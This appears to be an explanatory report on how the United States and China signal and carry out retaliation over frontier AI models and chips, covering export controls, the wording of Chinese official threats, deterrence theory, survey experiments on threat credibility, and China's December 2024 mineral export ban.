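# Signalling and Retaliation Between the United States and China over Frontier AI

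## Who makes the threats, and what each side can do to the other

Most of the companies that build the most capable AI systems are American or Chinese, and each government treats the other country's progress in AI as a matter of national security. American agencies restrict what Chinese companies may buy and accuse some of them of copying American models. Chinese ministries protest, and often promise a response without saying what it will be. American officials make open-ended threats too, usually by saying that sanctions are "on the table". Some of these threats have led to losses for companies, but others have led to nothing. Since October 2025, the two sides have continued these exchanges under a trade truce that their presidents reached in Busan, South Korea.

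### Models and chips

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Its developer can release it as a closed or an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves) on its own servers and sells access, so it can refuse a customer, block a whole country or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so anyone can download, alter and run them, and nobody can recall the copies.

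Chinese developers have increasingly promoted open-weight models while Anthropic and OpenAI keep theirs closed, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Much of the reason is commercial. The American companies spend heavily on training and recover the money by selling access, and they argue that a closed model is easier to guard against misuse. Chinese companies started from behind, and free downloads win them users abroad who would hesitate to send data to a server in China. They also argue that open models help security because defenders can inspect and adapt them. Although an American company can withhold a closed model from China, Washington cannot withdraw a Chinese model once people have downloaded it.

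The lead in frontier AI shifts quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world shortly after its July 2026 release, according to The New Indian Express, and ninth by mid-September.

Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, which costs far less than reaching the same ability unaided. AI companies everywhere use the technique, so the dispute is over permission. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation of American models. Beijing rejected the charge as unfounded and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy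 Institute told The New Indian Express that the allegations remained contested, but that Washington was starting to see a model's outputs as a form of technology transfer. This is the central issue in the dispute over Kimi K3.

Frontier models need very large numbers of specialised processors, and American companies, Nvidia above all, design the best ones. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful of these chips and much of the equipment for making them. Wilse-Samson, in *Foundations of Economic Statecraft*, calls these the most aggressive peacetime export controls the United States had ever imposed. They also apply abroad, because the United States claims authority over certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Washington has revised the details several times since, and each revision gives Beijing another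 occasion to respond.

### Who speaks for each state

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issues most threats of economic retaliation. It also runs the country's export controls, so it can usually carry out its threats. The Foreign Ministry answers reporters' questions at regular briefings and announces many of the sanctions on foreign arms makers and politicians. The Ministry of State Security handles intelligence and counter-intelligence and warns the public about foreign AI, but it administers none of the main trade tools.

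Chinese statements carry different levels of authority. Godwin and Miller's *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (2013), a US National Defense University study of Chinese military warnings, ranks them. A remark at a Foreign Ministry briefing is the lowest form of official protest. Above it come a formal statement by the ministry's spokesman, a statement in the name of the ministry, and, at the top, a statement by the government of the People's Republic. Among newspapers, only *People's Daily* speaks for the Communist Party's Central Committee, and only in its editorials and "commentator" articles. The state news agency Xinhua carries that kind of authority only when it transmits an authorised statement. *Global Times*, the tabloid that foreign reporters quote most readily, does not represent the government's official views, as RAND's *The Signal and the Noise* (2021) points out.

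Two days in September 2026 show why the ranking matters. After several American AI executives called for slower development, *Global Times* denounced a "Cold War playbook" and *China Daily* a "coordinated play". The Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said more mildly that fearmongering and confrontation would serve nobody. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure, and CNA reported that Chen wanted stronger AI security. The newspapers used the sharpest language, but Chen, who had the most authority of the four, proposed a defensive remedy.

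Authority in Washington is more scattered. The Commerce Department writes the chip rules and keeps the Entity List, the Treasury imposes financial sanctions, and the White House can order, suspend or trade away in negotiations much of what either does. Congress can bind them all by passing a law, but a threat from a single member has no legal force. Other agencies have their own powers. On 31 July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security added more than 40 Chinese entities to a forced-labour list, one day after the two countries' chief trade negotiators had spoken by video. MOFCOM said the timing made the move worse. The timing could reflect bad faith or an agency following its own schedule, and it is hard for Beijing to tell which.

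### What each tool does to a company

| Tool | Who applies it | Effect on a company |
|---|---|---|
| **China** | | |
| Export control list for dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses) | MOFCOM | Chinese suppliers may not send it dual-use goods, such as certain drone parts or minerals |
| Unreliable entity list | MOFCOM, with other ministries | Beijing may bar it from trading with or investing in China, fine it and refuse entry to its staff |
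| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | Foreign Ministry and other ministries | Beijing may freeze its assets in China, forbid Chinese firms to deal with it and deny visas to its executives |
| Security reviews | Cyberspace regulator, MOFCOM | An investigation may end with its products shut out of part of the Chinese market |
| **United States** | | |
| Entity List | Commerce Department | Suppliers need a licence, which Commerce often refuses, to send it controlled American technology |
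| Chip licences | Commerce Department | Sellers need permission to ship advanced chips to China, whether or not the buyer is on a list |
| Financial sanctions | Treasury | Americans may not deal with it, US banks freeze its assets, and foreign banks that need dollars tend to drop it |
| Procurement bans | Congress and federal agencies | Government bodies may not buy its products |
| 1260H list of "Chinese military companies" | Defense Department | The Pentagon may not contract with it, and faces limits from 2027 on buying its goods through third parties |

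The 1260H list is named after a section of a defence law. In June 2026 the Pentagon added the AI developers Alibaba and Baidu to it, along with the carmakers BYD and NIO (Reuters, *China condemns US move to blacklist major tech firms over military links*, 2026). Few of these companies sell anything to the Pentagon. A listing doesn't freeze assets or stop shipments, so it mostly harms a company by damaging its reputation and making American investors and customers less willing to stay.

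The measures China can use against the United States are mostly new. Until about 2019, Beijing answered foreign pressure with customs delays and consumer boycotts, and often denied doing so. Kharon, a sanctions research firm, traces the change to the first trade war, when China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) announced an unreliable entity list for foreign companies that cut off supplies to Chinese ones. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law followed in 2021. Takshashila Institution's *China is Armed for an Age of Protracted Economic Warfare* (2026) describes the result as a toolkit that at times mirrors the American one. *China's New Sanctions Policy* (Xing, 2025) counts one formally announced Chinese sanction in 2019 and 15 in 2024. About 72 per cent of the 46 cases from 2019 to 2024 had American targets, and the most common penalties were entry bans and business restrictions.

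Li (2024) calls China's sanctions "performative" because the laws are harsh but enforcement is lenient, and much of the intended audience is at home. That fairly describes an asset freeze on an American missile maker with no assets in China, but not sanctions on a company that buys Chinese parts. When Beijing sanctioned the American drone company Skydio in October 2024, Chinese firms had to stop supplying it with critical components, and Xing reports that the company scrambled for alternatives. Raw materials give Beijing even wider reach. Gong (2026), in *China's Use of Economic Punishment*, puts China's share of the separation and refining of rare earths, the metals in many high-performance magnets, at about 91 per cent. Controls on such minerals became Beijing's strongest source of leverage over Washington. The harm to a company therefore depends much less on which list it is put on than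 on what it buys from the other country and whether anyone else sells it.

### How to read the official phrases

Chinese official statements use a small set of stock phrases, which foreign analysts have long read as levels of escalation. In trade disputes, they usually take "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" to record an objection, "necessary measures" to reserve the right to act, and "resolute countermeasures" to promise a response, generally if the other side goes ahead with an action or refuses to undo it. In these statements, a "countermeasure" is always a response to someone else's harmful act. When China decided in October 2025 to charge special port fees on American-linked ships, for example, MOFCOM described its countermeasures as "necessary acts of passive defense".

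The idea of a ladder comes from the study of war. Godwin and Miller ranked Beijing's military warnings roughly from least to most threatening, from telling an opponent that it is "playing with fire", through "China's forbearance has limits", to saying that China will certainly counterattack if attacked. Their clearest case is the border crisis with Vietnam, in which the warnings became more severe and came from more senior speakers. In early November 1978 the Foreign Ministry warned Hanoi not to mistake Chinese restraint for weakness. On 25 December a *People's Daily* editorial told Vietnam not to complain later that it had received no clear warning. Chinese troops crossed the border on 17 February 1979.

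Even in military crises, the ladder is a better guide to seriousness than to action. Godwin and Miller found that the sharpest warnings of the post-Cold War period came in 1999, over Taiwan, and no attack followed. They also caution that low-ranking commentators use many of the same expressions, so the authority of the source matters more than the wording. They describe an American ladder too, in which officials first say that no option is off the table, then that all options are on it, and finally that "the military option is on the table". American officials now use the same idiom about sanctions.

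Nobody has shown that the Chinese ladder holds for trade and technology, and the record of 2026 fits it poorly. MOFCOM's 13 June statement on the additions to the 1260H list used both the bottom and top rungs within a few paragraphs. It opened with strong dissatisfaction and ended by promising "resolute and forceful countermeasures" unless Chinese companies received fair treatment, according to Global Times' *China opposes US move to add Chinese firms to 'military companies' list* (2026). Nine days later China put 10 American entities on its export control list and barred government bodies from buying the products of 46 US companies, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop wrongdoings of adding Chinese firms* (2026). On 5 August MOFCOM used the supposedly milder phrase "necessary countermeasures" for steps it announced that same day, including tighter controls on drone exports to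 the United States and a national security investigation into imported office equipment.

English translations of China's statements vary. *Global Times* and Reuters quoted China as "strongly dissatisfied" on 13 June, while Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. listing certain Chinese firms as "military companies"* (2026) used "strongly deplores". A reader comparing the English versions could mistake the difference in wording for an escalation.

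An earlier threat was less alarming than its wording suggested because of who made it. In May 2019, after Washington moved to cut the telecoms company Huawei off from American chips, *People's Daily* hinted at a halt to rare earth exports and added "Don't say we didn't warn you!" The newspaper had used that expression before the wars with India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979, as *Don't say we didn't warn you* (2019) noted. China did not cut off rare earths that year, which looks like a failure of the ladder. But the commentary ran under a pseudonym, CNN (2019) reported, and under Godwin and Miller's rules a signed article does not speak for the Party. Argus Media thought it highly unlikely that the piece had appeared without official approval, but such approval does not make it an official warning.

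The best systematic evidence, *Just Do It* (2024), suggests that China does not follow the ladder. The paper examined 31 episodes of Chinese economic sanctions between 1990 and 2023. In 27, China imposed sanctions without admitting it. In the other four, all over American arms sales to Taiwan, it threatened sanctions openly and did not follow through, so in this sample an explicit threat was a sign of inaction. The paper's explanation is that unannounced sanctions are harder to challenge at the World Trade Organization, so Beijing speaks openly only where it can plausibly invoke national security.

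That finding only partly fits recent events. Beijing justified its June 2026 measures on grounds of national security and non-proliferation, which broadly fits the theory, but this time it threatened openly and then acted. It did the same in the 2025 tariff war. On 9 April MOFCOM vowed to "fight till the end" (Xinhua, *China has firm will, abundant means to take countermeasures*, 2025), and within two days China had raised its tariff on American goods to 125 per cent. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2025) found that China largely matched American tariff increases in both 2018 and 2025.

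Tone is a weak guide to what Beijing will do. *China, DIME, and innovative deterrence methodology* measured the sentiment of Beijing's public responses to foreign pressure and found them more negative towards criticism of censorship than towards military or economic measures. During the first trade war, Mei Xinyu, a researcher at the commerce ministry (MOFCOM), told Ouyang, a reporter for the news service MNI, that softer language did not mean a softer policy: "we prefer to take real measures". It is more useful to check whether a MOFCOM statement names a legal instrument, and which American action the threat depends on, than to compare words such as "resolute" and "necessary".

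## Why a state would threaten without saying what it will do

In June 2026, MOFCOM threatened countermeasures over the 1260H list but waited nine days to name them. Governments often prefer to leave their threats unspecified, and the theory of why they do comes mainly from the study of Cold War crises, in which the threatened response was war.

Much of that theory goes back to the American economist Thomas Schelling. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling used "deterrence" for threats meant to keep an opponent from acting, and "compellence" for threats meant to make an opponent act or undo something it has already done. A deterrent threat is passive, since nothing happens unless the opponent acts. The word "compellence" seems to have originated in the same book, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017).

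*Credible Commitments*, a set of university lecture notes, distinguishes deterrence from compellence by timing, initiative and monitoring. A government that wants to deter sets a tripwire and waits indefinitely, because the opponent has the next move. A government that wants to compel must act first, set a deadline, and check whether the other side has complied. The notes conclude that in practice threats suit deterrence and promises suit compellence.

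A Chinese warning against a chip rule that Washington had not yet adopted would be deterrence. MOFCOM's June demand was compellence, because the companies were already on the list and Washington would have had to reverse itself in public to comply. An open-ended threat suits deterrence better, because the threatening state can leave its response unspecified for years if nobody does what it warned against. A demand to undo something gives the target little reason to hurry if it has no deadline or stated penalty.

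### What the target has to believe

Slantchev's *Military Threats* argues that a threat of force works only if the opponent thinks the threatener is likely enough to act and expects the fighting to hurt enough compared with the concession demanded. The same two conditions apply to a trade threat. The target combines them by multiplying the cost of each possible response by its probability and adding up the results. If the total exceeds B, the target's gain from the act being deterred, the target refrains.

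In a hypothetical case, one government expects to gain 10, in arbitrary units, by cutting a rival off from a type of chip. The rival has warned of "necessary measures" without giving details. Officials in the first government see a 50 per cent chance of a mild response (a loss of 5), a 20 per cent chance of a severe one (a loss of 40) and a 30 per cent chance of no response. Their expected loss is 0.5 × 5 + 0.2 × 40 = 10.5, so they hold back. More sceptical officials, hearing the same warning, might see a 25 per cent chance of the mild response and a 5 per cent chance of the severe one. Their expected loss would be 0.25 × 5 + 0.05 × 40 = 3.25, so they would go ahead.

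The severe response accounts for 8 of the 10.5 even though the cautious officials think it unlikely, and this is the main attraction of vagueness. If the rival had announced the mild response and convinced everyone that it would follow, the expected loss would have been 5 and the threat would have failed. If it had announced only the severe response, the threat would have worked only if the officials put the chance of that response above 25 per cent, and they put it at 20. A state whose usable responses are small and whose large ones are hard to believe may do best by not saying which it will use.

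The sum assumes a target that holds back suffers no harm. If the cautious officials expected 2 in harm from the rival even if they held back, restraint would reduce their expected harm by only 8.5, and they would go ahead. A threat must therefore come with a promise that the target can avoid the punishment by complying. If the threatener is vague about the trigger as well as the response, the target will struggle to tell what complying requires.

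People sometimes liken unspecified threats to what Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, called "the threat that leaves something to chance". Schelling reasoned that a threat to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute was hard to believe, because no sane government would do so deliberately. A government could, however, take steps that might escalate beyond its control. Schelling pictured the brink of war as a slope that steepens gradually. Someone who steps onto it while roped to a rival puts both in danger without deciding to fall.

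With most of MOFCOM's unspecified threats, the target does not know what will happen, but the ministry still decides what to do. In Schelling's version, neither side fully controls the outcome, which makes the threat believable even when carrying it out on purpose would be mad. The closest parallel in the AI dispute is probably unintended. Agencies that act on their own schedules, as the Department of Homeland Security may have done with its July listings, can push a quarrel further than the leaders on either side wanted.

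### What the threatener gives up

The cautious and the sceptical officials in the invented case differ only in what they believe, so the threatening state has to persuade the sceptics to become cautious. Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, that "deterrence is about intentions", and that the hardest part is communicating one's own. Nations have bluffed, and they have also made sincere threats but changed their minds when the time came to act, which is much the same from the target's point of view.

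Theorists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it. A government can issue such a statement whether or not it intends to retaliate, so in principle the target should learn little from it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways for a leader to make a threat more credible. One is to sink costs, by spending money now on something, such as mobilising troops, that an uncommitted leader would not think worth the money. The other is to tie hands, by arranging to be worse off later if they back down. In Fearon's model leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, but tying hands carries the greater risk of war, since a leader who has made backing down too damaging may have to fight.

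The usual way for a leader to tie their own hands is to threaten in public. If voters or rivals at home would punish the leader for not following through, the leader has a reason to carry out the threat, and a foreign government that knows this has a reason to believe it. This punishment is called an audience cost, an idea Fearon introduced in 1994.

Audience costs explain how a vague threat preserves the threatener's freedom of action, and the invented case can be extended to show this. Suppose the rival would lose 6 in trade by retaliating. After a precise public threat, it would lose 8 in reputation by doing nothing, so it retaliates. After a promise of "necessary measures", it would lose only 2 by doing nothing, because nobody can point to a broken promise, so it lets the matter drop. But the target can make the same calculation, and if it does, it will lower its estimate of the chance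 of any response, which is one way to get from 10.5 to 3.25.

Leaders seem to accept that bargain. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including Suez, the Iran hostage crisis and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders thought it unwise to commit themselves with no way out. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that favoured a softer policy punished a leader merely for failing to carry out a threat. They also doubted that authoritarian governments look for audience costs when another state threatens them, which bears on how Beijing would interpret an American president's threats.

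Snyder and Borghard draw on an older survey of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no threat that created a commitment its maker did not already have. Leaders warned of unspecified "grave consequences" far more often than they threatened a particular military step. Those who did issue a clear ultimatum almost always did so because they were already resolved to fight, and sometimes because they wanted a justification for attacking. MOFCOM's announcement of 5 August fits this pattern, since the ministry was specific only once it had adopted the measures and had nothing left to bargain over.

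Fearon's theory has trouble explaining vague threats, as Fearon acknowledged. Leaders often make such threats and later back down, which never happens in the model. Fearon suggested that a leader may stay vague to avoid challenging the other side's reputation, alarming doves at home, or promising a reckless ally unconditional support.

A leader who has made a vague threat can also avoid carrying it out. According to Snyder and Borghard, the leader can claim that the threat did not cover what the opponent did, that the opponent has conceded something elsewhere, that a symbolic gesture has already fulfilled the threat, or that the real response will come later and by other means. The American boycott of the Moscow Olympics was a gesture of this kind. A Chinese asset freeze on a missile maker with no assets in China could serve the same purpose.

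Chinese leaders do not answer to voters, but they have at least one way to commit themselves in front of their public. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that when Beijing allows demonstrations against a foreign country, it shows foreigners something about its intentions, because protest is risky for an authoritarian government and difficult to suppress. This kind of signal suits a dispute over islands better than one over the outputs of language models.

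### Four kinds of costly signal

Sinking costs and tying hands are two of four ways to send a costly signal. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) classifies them by when the sender bears the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. The sender bears a sunk cost immediately, whatever it does later, and a tied-hands cost only if it later backs down. Quek added instalment costs, which the sender will bear in future whatever happens, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad, and reducible costs, which the sender bears now but can offset by following through. For example, a government pays for bomb shelters in advance, but the shelters reduce its losses if it goes to war.

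CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, applied the four kinds to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). The table lists CSET's examples beside the results of Quek's December 2017 experiments with 1,707 American adults. Each participant read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. The participant then rated, from 0 to 6, how likely X was to carry out the threat.

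| Signal | When the sender pays | Examples for AI | Average credibility at no, low and high cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public pledges to test models | 4.45, 4.18, 4.91 |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does next | Licensing rules for algorithms, large testing facilities | 3.42, 2.99, 4.27 |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continuing verification of AI systems, tools that account for chips in data centres | 4.00, 3.85, 4.35 |
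| Reducible cost | Now, with some of it offset if it keeps its word | Investment in more interpretable models, work on AI investment standards | 3.11, 4.04, 4.95 |

For three of the four kinds of cost, participants found a slightly costly threat no more believable than a costless one, perhaps because a small gesture suggests that the sender lacks resolve. Only reducible costs raised credibility at both low and high levels. If officials think the same way, attaching a token sanction to a vague threat adds little to its credibility.

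Costless threats evidently have some effect too. About 54 per cent of participants in the sunk-cost experiment believed one, and in Quek's earlier games, played for money, such threats deterred 51 per cent of an online sample and 56 per cent of a laboratory sample at MIT. The four costless threats were equivalent in substance, yet their scores ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording must have influenced people a good deal, so it is safer to compare scores within a row than between rows.

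Most of CSET's examples are ways to reassure a rival, so they have to be reversed to apply to threats of retaliation. Reducible costs are the most useful category here. If a government pays for a domestic substitute before it cuts off a foreign supplier, the money is already spent and the cut-off will hurt it less. Chinese spending on chip factories therefore makes Chinese threats against American chip companies easier to believe, and American spending on rare earth refining does the same for American threats of sanctions. These investments can have this effect even if neither government intends them as signals, and either may see the other's preparations as hostile, which is how a security dilemma begins. The laws Beijing has passed since 2019 are a similar preparation, because a ministry that already has the legal authority to act can do so sooner and with less effort.

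Such preparations can influence an opponent in a crisis. When President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba in October 1962, he also evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties, and Quek notes that this was among the last reports Khrushchev saw before writing to propose a settlement. The same batch included reports of a higher American nuclear alert and a journalist's leak that an attack was close, so it is impossible to say how much the hospital preparations mattered.

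Companies also send signals. One of CSET's examples is Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another developer had released something similar. CSET classes this as an instalment cost because the company gave up revenue it could not recover. But CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may weigh costs differently from governments. Not every signal is intentional, and a foreign ministry may mistake a commercial decision for a move by the state. According to research cited in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power after its AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go.

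Every threat needs an accompanying promise, and Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them, so that they would have less reason to attack or sabotage American AI development first. Private assurances are cheap talk. Public ones rely on audience costs, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained by it, and foreign governments might no longer be strong enough to punish anyone. Sunk and instalment costs also fail, because an aggressive United States would accept them just as willingly, since it would have even more to gain from being left alone until it was ready.

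They think reducible costs are more promising. Washington could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its word, though the sum might have to be enormous. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will confer such dominance, and point out that a rival who shares this doubt would need less reassurance. Their argument applies less to a dispute over chip licences, where neither side expects to escape the other's retaliation permanently.

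### Arguments over leaving the response blank

The strongest practical reason for vagueness is that a government often has to speak before it knows enough to decide. Snyder and Borghard, following Snyder and Diesing, explain that threats in a crisis serve both to put pressure on the opponent, which favours clarity, and to test how much risk the opponent will run, which favours ambiguity. When Washington announces a measure, Beijing may not know how strictly officials will enforce it, how many exceptions they will grant, or whether American companies will get it weakened. A promise of "necessary measures" lets MOFCOM object on the first day and choose its response after the details are clear.

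Vagueness can also make it easier for the target to give way. A specific threat puts both sides' reputations at stake, so an American official who then softened a rule would seem to have yielded to it. A specific threat also lets companies prepare. If Beijing announced that it might stop selling a particular mineral in three months, buyers would use that time to stockpile it and look for other suppliers.

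A state may also threaten vaguely because its agencies disagree about what to do. China's commerce, foreign and state security ministries may want different things, but all of them can endorse a phrase that commits none of them to using its powers. Similarly, an American official can say that sanctions are "on the table" while the Treasury and the Commerce Department disagree about whether to impose any. This explanation is plausible, but outsiders can rarely check it, because agencies that have agreed on a secret plan may issue the same vague statement.

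Vague threats are also useful at home. A spokesman can sound tough on the evening news without hurting exporters. Foreign officials know this, which weakens the threat abroad. If Beijing would make the same statement whether or not it meant to act, other governments cannot tell from the statement whether it will.

The target of a vague threat may misread it as well as disbelieve it. Psychological research that Snyder and Borghard summarise finds that people see an opponent as more unified than it is and attribute its behaviour to character when circumstances would explain it better. An American official may therefore take a bland phrase, drafted to satisfy several ministries, as evidence of a settled plan, and prepare for the response that would cost 40 when Beijing has only discussed the one that would cost 5.

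A target also needs to know which actions would trigger retaliation. The Commerce Department cannot tell from "Chinese companies must receive fair treatment" which listing, licence or investigation would do so. American threats of sanctions over distillation can be just as unclear if officials do not say how much copying, and by whom, would trigger them. A company that does not know how to avoid sanctions has less reason to change its behaviour.

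A government can say exactly what would trigger a response without saying what the response would be. Most of the advantages of vagueness come from this silence about the response, which leaves the target to fear the worst, gives the government time to decide, and makes it easier for its agencies to agree. Vagueness about the trigger makes it easier to back down, since the government can later say that nobody crossed the line, but it does little else for a state that wants compliance.

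### What the survey experiments found

In a conjoint experiment, members of the American public found more precise threats more credible. Conjoint experiments ask people to judge invented cases whose details vary at random, so the researcher can separate the effect of each detail. In this one, the threats varied in how specific and severe they were, whether the leader made them in public or private, and what reason the leader gave. Respondents found a threat less credible when the leader justified it by the need to protect a reputation. Making the threat in public made almost no difference, though in a separate conjoint experiment with Americans, public threats were slightly more persuasive than private ones.

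A survey experiment on nuclear threats supports vagueness more than this suggests. American presidents have long used "calculated ambiguity" to deter chemical and biological attacks, as when the first President Bush warned Saddam Hussein in 1991 that Iraq would pay a "terrible price". The political scientist Scott Sagan feared that even a hint of nuclear retaliation could force a president to carry it out to avoid looking weak. The experiment tested this "commitment trap", as Sagan called it, which would mean that vague threats do not preserve the threatener's freedom.

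In the experiment, 1,001 American adults read social media posts from a fictional President Smith, who had learned that North Korea was preparing a chemical attack. One group read only that news. A second group also read a vague threat that the response would be "absolutely overwhelming and devastating" and that all military options were on the table. A third group read that the United States would respond with its nuclear arsenal. In the scenario, North Korea then attacked Okinawa, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops, and the president responded with either nuclear or conventional force.

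The vague threat did not trap Smith into using nuclear weapons, at least as far as public approval was concerned. When he used only conventional force after making it, approval did not differ significantly from that in the group that had read no threat. Approval of the same decision was significantly lower after the explicit nuclear threat. Respondents who read the vague threat also disapproved more when Smith used nuclear weapons than when he did not.

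In a follow-up survey, people thought nuclear use only slightly more likely after the explicit threat than after the vague one, and the difference was not statistically significant. The vague threat was almost as menacing and did none of the political damage. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that precise threats are more credible, but Smith, the invented president, named the forbidden act, a chemical attack, and left open only the means of reply. Even "backing down" meant a conventional strike. A ministry that makes a threat over a loosely described grievance and then does nothing differs on both counts, so the findings may not apply to it.

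Evidence on Chinese public opinion is more directly relevant to MOFCOM. Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, ran two survey experiments in China on territorial and maritime disputes, one about a hypothetical crisis and one that reminded respondents of recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of "bluster", the paper's term for vague and ultimately empty threats. An authoritarian government can apparently face something like an audience cost, and can avoid it by staying vague.

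Li and Chen (2018), by contrast, found in experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults that empty threats and broken commitments brought substantial disapproval, because people worried about the country's international reputation. The two results are compatible if citizens disapprove only when a threat or commitment was clear enough to be broken, but neither study establishes how clear it must be. Respondents in China may also hesitate to criticise the government. Weiss and Dafoe examined whether such self-censorship had weakened their results. If it had, the public's disapproval of an explicit threat that isn't carried out would be greater than they measured.

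If bluster is popular at home, Beijing has a standing reason to use it, which gives Washington a reason to discount it. But some official rhetoric is still informative. An analysis of more than 10,000 *People's Daily* articles, covering 22 foreign crises and disputes between 1949 and 2020, found that the more important the newspaper said a dispute was, the more likely China was to escalate. *Just Do It*, by contrast, found that Beijing did not carry out its explicit threats of economic sanctions. The two findings can both be true, because Beijing's statements about what is at stake are separate from its statements about what it will do. The *People's Daily* analysis did not set out to test whether the pattern it found extends to disputes over chips and AI models.

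Another limit of these surveys is that respondents don't make the decisions. They read about a threat and its outcome within a few minutes, so a broken promise is hard to miss. Snyder and Borghard doubt that ordinary news coverage makes it so plain. Leaders can also explain why they backed down. In a survey experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, audience costs shrank dramatically when the president could point to new information that made backing down sensible. Unlike respondents, officials assessing a threat from abroad have intelligence reports, a record of what the other government did last time, and companies telling them what a cut-off would cost.

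Quek cites an earlier study as a reason to take the surveys seriously anyway. Members of a political elite in that study responded to costly signals much as the general public did. The study, like most of this work, concerned military threats. None of these experiments tested how people decide whether to license a chip while a foreign ministry is promising "necessary measures". Public opinion surveys also cannot rule out that leaders expect to be punished for an empty threat even when the public would forgive them. A leader who expects punishment may carry out a vague threat that nobody at home would have held them to.

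## Threats that China carried out, 2024 to 2026

In four episodes between December 2024 and August 2026, Beijing objected to an American measure, usually promised an unspecified response, and then imposed restrictions within two weeks. American officials judging a new warning from MOFCOM can learn from these episodes how quickly China acts, whom it targets and how much harm it is willing to cause. The episodes cannot show how often China acts, because they include only cases in which it did.

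### The minerals ban of December 2024

On 28 November 2024 a reporter asked MOFCOM's spokesman, He Yadong, about an email from the US Chamber of Commerce. The chamber had told its members to expect new export restrictions that could cover up to 200 Chinese chip companies, perhaps that week. "If the US insists on escalating the export control, China will take necessary measures", He Yadong replied, according to MOFCOM (2024). The threat came very late to deter the new rules, since Washington had evidently almost finished writing them.

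The Commerce Department published new export controls on 2 December 2024. Its export control bureau, BIS, said in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) that they were meant to impair China's ability to make advanced chips for weapons and AI. According to CSIS's *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet*, the rules covered 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three software tools and advanced memory chips, and the department added 140 companies to the Entity List. Investors considered the package mild, but Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* disagreed because the measures centred on Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, on which China's hopes of making its own advanced chips largely depend.

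Late that evening MOFCOM promised "firm actions", again without naming any (Zhong, 2024, *China slams US tighter chip export controls*). The next day it banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. In the full order, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), MOFCOM also forbade all dual-use exports to American military users and tightened checks on graphite. It warned that anyone in any country who passed the Chinese materials on to an American buyer would be legally responsible. It cited national security and non-proliferation and did not mention chips.

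China could ban exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States because it dominated production. In 2024 it made 98.8 per cent of the world's refined gallium and 59.2 per cent of its refined germanium, according to figures from the consultancy Project Blue in Reuters' *China bans export of key minerals to US* (2024). It mined 48 per cent of the world's antimony in 2023. Chipmakers use gallium and germanium, and antimony goes into ammunition, batteries and night-vision goggles. Beijing had already restricted gallium, germanium and graphite in 2023, after American chip controls, but those rules applied to buyers everywhere. CSIS noted that the 2024 ban was the first Chinese mineral restriction aimed at the United States alone.

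The ban stopped little trade because earlier restrictions had already stopped most of it. Chinese customs recorded no shipments of gallium or germanium metal to the United States in the first ten months of 2024. China's total exports of antimony products fell 97 per cent in October, after new controls took effect. CSIS therefore called the ban "largely symbolic".

American imports of gallium metal rose afterwards. Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, a US Geological Survey summary, put them at about 25,000 kilograms in 2025, up from 11,000 the year before, at an average price about 30 per cent higher. The 2025 imports cost about $15 million, and American consumption barely changed. Much of this metal probably originated in China, which produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium. S&P Global reported that Japan and South Korea refine low-purity Chinese gallium into purer material. If the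 American imports came from these refiners, MOFCOM either did not apply its resale rule to them or did not enforce it. American imports of a wider group of gallium and germanium materials did fall at first, by 36 per cent between December 2024 and February 2025.

Antimony buyers suffered more. The price rose from $9.80 a pound in August 2024, when China announced its first controls, to $18.10 in December and $27.50 in June 2025, according to USGS's *Antimony* (2026). Nearly half of that rise had come by December, so the ban can explain only part of it. The sums were small for the economy as a whole. USGS had estimated that a complete cut-off of gallium and germanium would cost the United States $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 per cent of its annual output.

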